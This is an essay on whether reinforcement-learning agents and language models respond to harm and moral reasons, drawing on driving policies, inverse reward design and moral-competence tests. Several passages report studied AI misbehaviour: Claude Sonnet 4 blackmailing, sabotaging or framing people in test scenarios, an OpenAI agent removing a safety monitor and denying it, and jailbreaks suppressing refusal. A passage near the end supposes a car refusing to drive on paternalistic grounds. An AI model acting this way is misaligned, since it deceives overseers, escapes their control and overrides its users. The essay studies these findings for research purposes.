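An aversion that began with penalties can still become a concern for somebody else. A boy who first stopped hitting his sister to avoid being sent to his room may later stop because it hurts her. So the fact that a machine's aversion to harm came from penalties isn't a good reason to dismiss it, though people sometimes do.

But the same point applies to the argument for machines, which relies on a shared origin. Cushman writes that a model-free learner knows that a move feels good but "has no idea why". The stored value doesn't refer to any outcome, which is why people recoil from hitting a doll, and why a rat trained to press a lever for food may keep pressing when it is full. A model-free aversion to pushing is an aversion to the act itself, even though it exists because pushing hurt people.

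EthicAR's policy is therefore more like the human reflex than human concern. The car and people learn in the same way, but that is no reason to say that harm guides the car's actions, because the human reflex alone doesn't meet that standard. People meet it because they can recognise that somebody would be hurt and act on that.

In people, the two also remain connected. Crockett points out that someone can imagine an action's consequences and use them to retrain its stored value, much as some algorithms learn from simulated experience. This way, a paramedic can become less reluctant to press hard on a patient's chest. EthicAR's policy can't revise its habits by thinking about whom they protect.

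Arpaly and Schroeder also require that the agent desire the right thing under the right concepts. An agent that wants to keep a moving rectangle at a distance doesn't thereby want a cyclist to be unhurt, even if the rectangle is a cyclist. EthicAR's policy receives positions and speeds, and nothing in its inputs connects these with pain or death. So a supporter of the reward theory can deny that this car has moral worth. A language model is a harder case, because it has at least learned how people write about injury and why it matters to them.

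### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. The second is that even a machine that never made a moral mistake would not act for the right reasons.

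Purves and colleagues compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but doesn't treat the fact that an action would harm someone as a reason against it. They think there is something wrong with sending him to war when an ordinary soldier could go instead. They argue that a machine can't act for moral reasons either, whether doing so requires beliefs and desires or an ability to see a fact as counting in favour of an action.

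Their objection has to require that an agent be guided by moral reasons, because the soldier already conforms to them. It is more persuasive about motives than about what we should use. They hope it doesn't count against autonomous technology in general, and it probably doesn't count for much against self-driving cars. If a self-driving car hit half as many pedestrians as a human driver who cared about them, choosing the human driver would be worse for pedestrians.

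The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also distinguishes conforming to a rule from accepting it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he describes an observer who watches a traffic signal for some time and comes to treat a red light as a sign that cars will probably stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. Drivers who accept the rule have what Hart calls an internal point of view. They treat the red light as a reason to stop, and criticise themselves and others for driving through it.

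A policy that stops at red lights because stopping led to higher returns produces the regularity that the observer sees, but it lacks the critical attitude. If EthicAR has a near miss after deployment, nothing in the policy treats it as a mistake. The training algorithm did correct such mistakes, but by a standard the designers set.

Hart's requirement isn't specifically moral, however, because he allows that people can accept rules out of habit, a wish to do as others do, or long-term self-interest. Kant's shopkeeper might sincerely accept the rules of honest trade, and feel embarrassed when he breaks them, because he thinks those rules are good for shopkeepers. So a machine with an internal point of view might still have no moral commitment.

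### What one number can't distinguish

Knoks and Slavkovik sort ethical vocabulary into classes and ask which part of a reinforcement learner each class could describe. "Right" and "good" can describe actions and policies, while "fitting" and "justified" describe responses. For example, donating to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is a fitting response, but donating because most doctors have brown eyes is not, even though the charity receives the same money.

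They then suppose that a separate reward function represents morality. On their account, an action is right if it belongs to the policy with the highest return under that function, and choosing it is fitting for the same reason. But this doesn't distinguish the two donors, because the best policy includes the donation whatever the motive. Under their mapping, we can call a policy's actions fitting without knowing why it selects them, so the mapping can't show that reasons guide its choices.

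Knoks and Slavkovik are more critical of the reward itself. One could treat a negative reward as a reason against an action, or as an amount of badness. Either way, there is only one kind of reason or badness, while ordinary choices involve several. Smoking a cigarette is pleasant and unhealthy, and going for a run is uncomfortable and healthy. A single number can give the overall balance for each, but not the considerations on either side. Because reasons differ in kind, they also doubt that we can always add them up.

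Their example is a version of the video game Pac-Man by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues (2019). In the ordinary game, Pac-Man earns points for eating dots, and for eating ghosts while they are "scared". Noothigattu and colleagues wanted an agent that played well without eating ghosts. They gave an algorithm demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and it inferred a reward function that would explain them.

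| Event | Ordinary reward | Reward learned from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +0.003 |
| Eating all the dots | +500 | +0.55 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 | −0.97 |
| Colliding with an unscared ghost | −500 | −0.23 |

Researchers trained one Pac-Man policy on each of two reward functions, and a third component selected which one to use at each moment. A setting determined whether Pac-Man mostly spared the ghosts or mostly collected points.

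Knoks and Slavkovik object to calling the policy trained on the learned rewards the ethical one, because these rewards mix an intended moral penalty with the ordinary aims of the game. Eating a ghost lowers the reward by 0.97, which is about as bad as missing 340 dots, and losing to a ghost lowers it by 0.23. Nothing in the rewards marks the first as wrong and the second as merely bad play.

A designer could separate morality from winning by putting the penalty for eating ghosts in its own reward function. That function still wouldn't specify whether Pac-Man should spare the ghosts because they suffer, because he promised to, or because they belong to somebody. These reasons lead to the same play until he meets a ghost that can't suffer or one that releases him from his promise.

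### Intermediate positions

Some philosophers have described kinds of agency between a thermostat's and a person's. In 2006 James Moor distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent avoids bad outcomes because its designers built it that way, like an aircraft's autopilot or a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical categories and uses them to decide what to do. Moor also described full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentions and free will.

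By this classification, EthicAR is an implicit ethical agent. The cost function used to train it contains explicit principles for sharing out risk, but the policy doesn't use them when it drives. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues uses such principles to score possible paths on the road, so it is much closer to an explicit agent, even if the two cars drive identically. But a system can apply an ethical formula without being committed to it.

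Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents in a modest sense, while those trained by supervised learning, which learn to match correct answers, are not. Both learn to produce particular outputs for particular inputs, but in reinforcement learning the reward depends on what happens after the output, so the learning is sensitive to what the output is good for.

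Butlin also holds that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons. A planning car that brakes because it predicts a collision would then act for a reason, whereas EthicAR would have only a more basic kind of agency. This challenges the idea that no machine can act for reasons. But it doesn't show that the car acts for a moral reason, since a burglar who plans ahead also acts for reasons.

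Julia Haas is more optimistic about what agents can learn from reward. In 2020 Haas proposed "moral gridworlds", simple environments in which agents learn to value and respond to moral content. One is based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The agent has to trade off profit against fairness.

Haas says that the game appears to track fairness but doesn't yet explain it, and that a model needs only a benchmark of human behaviour. Matching human behaviour is a reasonable aim for psychology, but an agent could do so by offering half the money because low offers get refused. Like the shopkeeper, it would be acting fairly out of self-interest.

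### Testing language models for moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues apply a stricter standard to language models. They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that tests should measure competence, partly because it helps to predict how a model will behave. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives organ transplant decisions as an example of where this would matter.

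One obstacle is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more obstacles. Moral questions involve many interacting considerations, some of them irrelevant, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one of its own.

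Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that most existing tests can't detect these problems, because they mainly check whether a model's verdicts match human ones. A model that had memorised common opinions could pass. In 2025 Kilov and colleagues tried to do better by scoring how well models identify, weigh and combine morally relevant features, compared with ethicists.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) asked leading models to write marking schemes for moral analyses of particular cases, which covered 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. It concludes that earlier reports of poor moral reasoning were overstated. This is good evidence that current models recognise moral reasons, and no driving policy trained from randomly initialised weights could do anything similar. But a model could recognise moral reasons without being motivated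 by them, just as the shopkeeper could write an excellent essay on why it is wrong to cheat children without that being his reason for treating them honestly.

The evidence about whether these reasons affect what models do is less encouraging. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave moral dilemmas to 13 models. Regardless of the model's size or how the researchers prompted it, nearly all the answers used the language of universal principles, the highest level on a well-known scale of moral development that few adults reach. In some models, the justification didn't fit the action that the model chose. Those models may still have moral commitments, since people also give high-minded reasons for things they do out of habit. But their stated reasons are poor evidence of their real ones.

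Researchers also have not agreed on what a better test would measure. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes testing for structural conditions, without first deciding which moral views a model ought to have or using people as the standard. It presents this as a complement to another 2026 approach, by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, which examines whether the justification for a decision survives criticism. However, a good justification may have nothing to do with why the model made the decision. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that tests use different definitions of competence, and so lead to different conclusions about what the models can do.

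### Agents built around reasons

Engineers could build reasons into an agent instead of looking for them inside a trained network. Knoks and Slavkovik mention a small group of researchers who work with normative reasons, including Federico Faroldi, whose *Reasons-based artificial agents* appeared in 2026. Knoks has also worked on estimating how much weight different reasons should have.

Suppose a car stores "a child is in the road" as a reason to brake and "a lorry is close behind" as a reason not to, and derives its decision from both. If someone asks why it braked, the explanation can be that a child was in the road, which is better than saying that braking had the higher expected return. The reason against braking is still stored, and can explain why the car then pulled over to let the lorry pass.

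But one can also ask why the presence of a child is a reason to brake. Knoks and Slavkovik say that answering this kind of question requires a substantive moral theory, perhaps about suffering or respect for persons. If the designers simply entered the reason in a list, they may know the answer, but the car has no representation of it. Such a car could meet the standard of guidance by harm if its reasons mention harm and determine what it does. For guidance by reasons, it would also have to recognise when a stored reason no longer applies or when one is missing from the list.

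### Verbal and real disagreements

Several apparent disagreements are only about the word "moral". A car is a moral agent under Floridi and Sanders's broad definition, even if it doesn't meet the standard of conformity. Purves and colleagues deny that machines act for moral reasons, and both claims can be true of the same car. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, call harm aversion a moral sentiment and define it as a distaste for harming others. This definition is useful for measuring people's choices but doesn't specify what the distaste is based on. Li and Okhrin write that EthicAR's paths reflect "moral responsibility", but their tests support a much narrower claim, that the paths meet the standard of conformity in certain simulated scenes.

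Other disagreements would remain even if everybody used the word the same way. Arpaly and Schroeder think the right desire is enough for moral credit, however the agent acquired it. Sripada denies that a reinforcement learner can be responsible for acting on an aim it could never revise. Butlin thinks searching ahead with a model can amount to acting for reasons, but Purves and colleagues think machines lack the mental states this requires. Experiments on a network can show which considerations change its behaviour, but they can't settle what it takes to act for a reason or to deserve credit.

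## What it would take to respond to ethical considerations beyond the reward

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a deep puddle at a bus stop and will soak the people in the queue unless it slows down. Its reward function has no term for splashing, so the only effect of slowing down that counts towards its reward is a second's delay. A considerate human driver would slow down anyway.

To do the same, the car needs enough information to tell that people are about to get soaked. It also has to give this some weight, although it was never trained to by a penalty, and do so reliably, including at other bus stops, in the dark, and when a passenger is late for work. EthicAR fails the first requirement because its policy receives people's positions and speeds but nothing about water. The agents in *MoralityGym* are better placed, since they observe what kind of character is at each position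 and whether it has come to harm. But the agent trained on the task reward alone had the same information and mostly ignored it.

A designer could add splashing to the reward function. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, go further and replace hand-set penalties with formulas that specialists already use. In one of their simulations, a drone delivers emergency aid, and its reward for each place depends on the product of the predicted deaths, people affected and cost of damage there. They report that these rewards were more consistent than hand-set ones and performed better. But the formulas also contain value judgements. Predicted damage rises with an area's GDP, so if two areas have the same predicted deaths and the same number of people affected, the richer one counts as needing aid more. Adding considerations to the reward also doesn't make an agent respond to those still left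 out.

### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent that copes with new conditions probably has to know something about causes. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but holding the needle up won't prevent it. A causal model represents what affects what, so an agent can use it to predict the result of changing something.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that sufficiently robust agents must have learned such a model. They consider an agent that faces many possible changes to its environment and knows which one has occurred. Let σ be a change, π_σ the agent's policy after it, π\*_σ the best policy after it, and *U* the utility that the agent should maximise. The agent is robust if, for every σ in a large set, it comes within δ of the best possible result:

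$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}_\sigma}[U]-\delta$$

An observer who knows *U* can then reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. The model becomes more accurate as δ gets smaller, and it is exact for a perfect agent.

For example, at the crossing with the parked van, the car brakes when the chance that somebody steps out is above one in 54. Suppose an observer doesn't know that chance, but can tell the car that a fence keeps people off the road on a certain share of days. If the car has learned that the chance is one in ten without the fence, it will stop braking once the fence is up on more than about 81.5 per cent of days, because the remaining risk, 0.185 × 0.1, is then about one in 54. The observer can therefore calculate the one-in-ten chance from the share of days at which the car stops braking. Richens and Everitt's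 proof applies the same method to every probability and causal link that affects the utility.

The theorem requires the agent to handle changes to every variable in the environment, and it holds for almost all tasks, except very finely balanced ones. It also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment, and that the agent's action doesn't change the conditions on which its utility depends. The crossing meets this last condition if braking doesn't affect whether the pedestrian steps out, but a whole drive doesn't, because each manoeuvre affects what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can pursue many goals requiring several steps.

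The theorem is less helpful for the puddle than it looks, though, because the model that an observer can reconstruct covers only the variables that affect the agent's utility. If soaking people makes no difference to the return, a car can be perfectly robust without learning anything about splashes. So the theorem gives us reason to expect an agent to know about the harms its designers penalised, but not about those they left out.

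Even a complete causal model wouldn't make the car considerate. Richens and Everitt also prove that such a model is enough to find good policies for any objective defined over its variables. A car that could predict every splash could use those predictions to keep people dry, to soak as many as possible, or to keep its own windscreen clean. They write that robust control requires "understanding", meaning a causal model, but Kant's shopkeeper has that kind of understanding and is honest only out of self-interest.

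They also suggest that the causal model inside a capable agent could support formal definitions of harm, such as the counterfactual one. The counterfactual definition may need more than the theorem provides. The kind of causal model they reconstruct predicts how a treatment changes the death rate, but counterfactual harm depends on whether the particular patients who died would have recovered without the treatment.

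### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers could build an agent that doesn't take its reward function literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for the terrain she expects, which doesn't include lava. When the robot meets lava, the reward function assigns it an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it.

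Their proposal is that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wanted. They assume that she is more likely to choose a reward function the better the resulting behaviour is, by her true standard, in the environment she had in mind. Rewards here are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let *w̃* be the weights Alice wrote, *M̃* the training environment, and *φ̃* the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows *w̃* there. The probability that her true weights are *w* is then

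$$P(w\mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\!\left(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

*P*(*w*) is how probable the robot thought *w* was beforehand, and β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. *Z̃*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. A candidate *w* therefore gains support only if the reward function Alice chose does well, judged by *w*, compared with the others she could have written.

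There was no lava in training, so the robot's lava count is zero whatever Alice wrote. The lava weight is always multiplied by zero, so it affects neither the exponential nor *Z̃*. If the robot started with independent beliefs about each kind of terrain, it has learned about grass and dirt, but its belief about lava hasn't changed.

That uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the detour takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or 10 points. On average the direct route scores −4 and the detour −8, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it plan for the worst plausible weights, under which the direct route scores −14 and the detour −8.

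They tested this on small maps with lava on 5 per cent of the squares. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers for each square, which varied with the terrain. When Alice's reward depended directly on those numbers, the robot avoided lava about as well as it did with a detector. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that was trained only on familiar terrain and could mistake lava for the target.

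In another test, two sensors agreed about the terrain in training but disagreed afterwards, and the robot headed for a target that both confirmed. The town where everybody uses the marked crossings poses a similar problem. A planning car that reasoned like Alice's robot would treat it as equally plausible that the penalty was for driving over occupied stripes or for driving at people, so it would brake for a pedestrian between crossings.

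Inverse reward design also sensibly interprets penalties set by trial and error. The designer who cut her collision penalty from 100 points to 10 because the car wouldn't move hadn't changed her mind about injuries. An agent that uses this method treats the 10 only as evidence that the resulting driving was good in her tests. But the method needs a model of how the car responds to rewards, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a nearly optimal planner. Such a planner might have driven well with the penalty at 100. If it drives a little more recklessly at 10, the agent may wrongly infer that the designer accepts the extra risk.

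Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. A car that plans this way might stop on a motorway for a carrier bag. The planner also needs a reference point that counts as zero. If that is the starting position, an unsure robot stays where it is, which may be safe in a car park but isn't in the fast lane. In the researchers' tests, the average behaviour in training worked best as the reference point, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

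They suggest that the robot should also ask its designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the robot ask the designer to compare possible reward functions.

Whether it asks or infers, the agent can learn only what its designer wants. If Alice doesn't care about people in bus queues, a car that understands her perfectly will soak them. The agent also can't infer a concern that none of its candidate rewards can express. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models both the designer's true reward and the written one as depending only on the outcome, however it came about. If all the candidates are like this, no amount of evidence could give a car a reason to avoid a bluff that leaves everyone where they would have been anyway.

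### Concepts of harm from text

Language models acquire a concept of harm without anybody defining it. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) explains why a definition is hard to write. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being, but nobody has turned this into a general constraint because harm means such different things in different settings. Developers have nevertheless made language models less toxic by having people rank their answers, without first specifying everything that counts as toxic. A model that has read about wet clothes and inconsiderate drivers also has information about the bus stop that EthicAR lacks.

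A model that has such information may not act on it. In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games that scores an agent's harmful, deceptive and power-seeking choices separately from its progress in the game. Agents trained to collect points often behaved badly to get them, and instructions to behave morally reduced this behaviour but also lowered scores. The models they tested are long out of date, but later tests such as *MoralityGym* also score success and conduct separately.

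In later work, presented in 2025, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi tested whether a language model can apply what it learns from a moral reward to new situations. They trained a small model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One moral reward penalised the model for betraying a player who had just cooperated, and another rewarded it according to the players' combined score. Some of the resulting strategies carried over to other games with different payoffs.

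This is direct evidence that a penalty can change conduct where it never applied. But the new games still had two players, a few possible moves and a table of payoffs. A habit of returning cooperation might transfer between such games as easily as concern for the other player would, but it wouldn't help anyone in everyday situations that lack this structure.

Research on models' internal activity gives another reason for caution. In 2025 Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that language models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Artificially strengthening the internal pattern for harmfulness made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the pattern for refusal tended to make them refuse without changing their assessment of the request. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, weakened the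 refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern in place. Training models to accept harmful requests also barely affected the harmfulness pattern.

So a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. This fits a suggestion Tennant and colleagues report, that fine-tuning may only put a "safety wrapper" around an otherwise unaltered model. The study concerned requests, and a model that recognises a harmful request may still overlook harm its own actions would cause while carrying out a harmless one.

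### Training on the reasons behind rules

Some companies now try to connect a model's knowledge of harm to its conduct by training it on the reasons for its rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, is a long description of the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list.

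*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime when a fictional scenario gave it a motive. They first used about 10,000 training examples in which the model resisted a similar temptation. They then generated new examples with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and be transparent, and removed the instruction before training. In these examples, the model more often explained why it was declining.

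In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. These examples contained no temptations for the model. In the last step of producing them, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of scenario.

| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
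| None added | 22% |
| Model resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| Model resists and discusses its ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | 1% |
| Model advises a user about the user's dilemma | 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of temptations and used about 1/28 as much text, even though the advice looked much less like the test. Models trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of conduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

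Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness. The researchers say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

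These results support the idea that a model can learn to give weight to considerations in situations its training didn't cover, but they don't establish that the reasons themselves produced the change. The better examples also differed in tone and thoroughness, and they may have taught the model what sort of character it is, much as insecure code did in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, and a model whose scruples depend on the name it is given doesn't seem very committed to them.

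Another experiment better isolates the role of reasons. Researchers at Anthropic gave models different documents explaining the values behind certain preferences, then trained them all on the same examples of cheese preferences. When asked about art, transport and politics, the models expressed different values, each consistent with the explanation it had been given. The cheese examples were ambiguous, like the drives in the town where stripes and people always appeared together, and the explanations determined how the models generalised from them.

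According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the training documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just include both. Specifications that explained their rules also generalised better than plain lists, which models tended to reinterpret. But preferences about cheese involve no trade-off for the model, and the method works as well for bad reasons as for good ones.

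OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, which would cover the puddle.

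The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach them the values.

### A test for a driving agent

Designers could change a simulated scene in four ways to test whether a car responds to ethical considerations beyond its reward. They must first make sure that the car can detect what matters. In the puddle case, its inputs must include water, and its training must include unpenalised splashes so that it has a chance to learn that driving through puddles can splash people.

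The first change separates the penalty from the cue that accompanied it in training. If the car only ever met pedestrians on marked crossings, the tester puts people on unmarked stretches of road and also includes marked crossings with nobody on them. A car that still brakes for the people has learned to respond to more than the markings.

The second change introduces a harm that the reward function did not penalise. The tester compares how the car approaches a puddle beside an exposed queue, an equally close queue behind a glass screen, and an empty bus stop. If the car slows for both queues, it may just have learned to be careful around people, which is useful but less than we are looking for. If it slows only for the exposed queue, it is responding to the risk of splashing people. With a car controlled by a language model, the tester could add that the people are film extras who have asked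 to get soaked. If the car then keeps its speed, it is also responding to their consent.

The third change sets the safety of the people in the car against that of people outside it. Suppose the car can't stop and must hit either a heavy, empty, parked lorry at 5 metres per second or a pedestrian at 10. Under Li and Okhrin's injury formula, the people in the car have a 0.027 chance of serious injury if it hits the lorry and 0.012 if it hits the pedestrian, so a selfish cost is lower for hitting the pedestrian. The pedestrian's own chance of serious injury would be 0.059. The average and equality terms of the ethical cost then add up to 0.082 for hitting the pedestrian and 0.041 for hitting the lorry, and the worst-injury term is also lower for the lorry. An ethical policy and a selfish one should therefore choose differently. The tester would have to train both with equal collision penalties,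 because EthicAR's reward function deducts more for hitting a pedestrian than for hitting a vehicle.

The result depends on the speeds. If the car would hit the lorry at 10 metres per second too, the two terms come to 0.096 for the lorry, and even the ethical cost is lower for hitting the pedestrian, partly because this divides the risk more equally. A policy that had learned the ethical cost perfectly would then fail the test because of a flaw in the cost itself.

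The last change is to the network's internal activity. The tester first trains a probe, a small program that predicts from this activity whether somebody is about to get hurt. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the policy may not use it. So the tester also alters the activity to represent an injury that isn't going to happen, and checks whether the car brakes. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment of this kind on a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers changed the model's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match.

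| Change | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the stripes | The car still brakes for people | It has learned more than the cue |
| Add the puddle | It slows only for the exposed queue | It gives weight to a harm that no penalty covered |
| Set its safety against a pedestrian's | It accepts more risk to itself | Its care for others isn't a by-product of self-protection |
| Alter the represented injury | It brakes when nobody is in danger | The representation affects its choice |

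If a car produced all four results, we would have good grounds to say that harm guides its behaviour. Only the case of the film extras tests whether reasons guide it too, and that case covers only one reason, consent. A car that failed the puddle test might still be very safe, since most of what makes a car dangerous is already in its reward function.

Designers shouldn't use these scenes for both training and testing. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a test can improve the result without much improving conduct elsewhere, which makes the remaining problems harder to find. A car controlled by a language model might also behave well because it recognises the test, so some versions should look like ordinary traffic.

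### Departing from what the designers intended

An agent that acts on considerations nobody rewarded may act on some that its designers would reject. A car that slows down to avoid splashing pedestrians might also refuse to set off because it judges that walking would be healthier for its passenger. Constantin reports a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. That agent may not have thought it was doing right, but one that did might behave the same way.

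Inverse reward design limits such departures by having the agent pursue what its designers probably wanted. When that is unclear, the agent acts cautiously or asks. This works better for a robot that can wait for an answer than for a car that will reach a puddle in two seconds.

OpenAI says a model should raise its concerns but leave the decision to people. In the passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI rejects literal obedience, because it fails in cases nobody anticipated, and also rejects a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences and help them reflect, without treating its own prediction as their decision. It must also support correction and shutdown. Mowshowitz welcomes much of this but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they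 don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

Anthropic's training includes similar deference. Kutasov and colleagues got their best examples by adding an instruction to object loudly to unjust rules while "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision". The fall in misbehaviour from 22 to 3 per cent may therefore be due partly to deference as well as to concern for the victims. The test can't separate the two, because a model that defers to people and a model that cares about them would both refuse to blackmail an engineer.

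A deferential agent can refuse an order without resisting control. For example, a car can refuse to drive into a crowd and still let its owner switch it off. This is a reply to the obvious objection that a deferential agent is only as good as the people it defers to.

Tennant and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Railton's argument that moral reasoning will be more robust to attack if it is part of an agent's training from the start and bound up with its other abilities. That robustness would also make the agent's ethics harder to correct if the designers got them wrong.

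Deference also gives no say to most of the people whom a harm penalty protects. In OpenAI's chain of command, as Newsroom America describes it, the company sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within whatever the developers allow. Pedestrians can't direct the model at all, though the limits on harm still protect them. Mowshowitz notes that the update lets users override the principle of controlling side effects. If such a model were driving, a passenger in a hurry might be able to tell it to ignore the puddle, and the people in the queue would have no authority to make it slow down.
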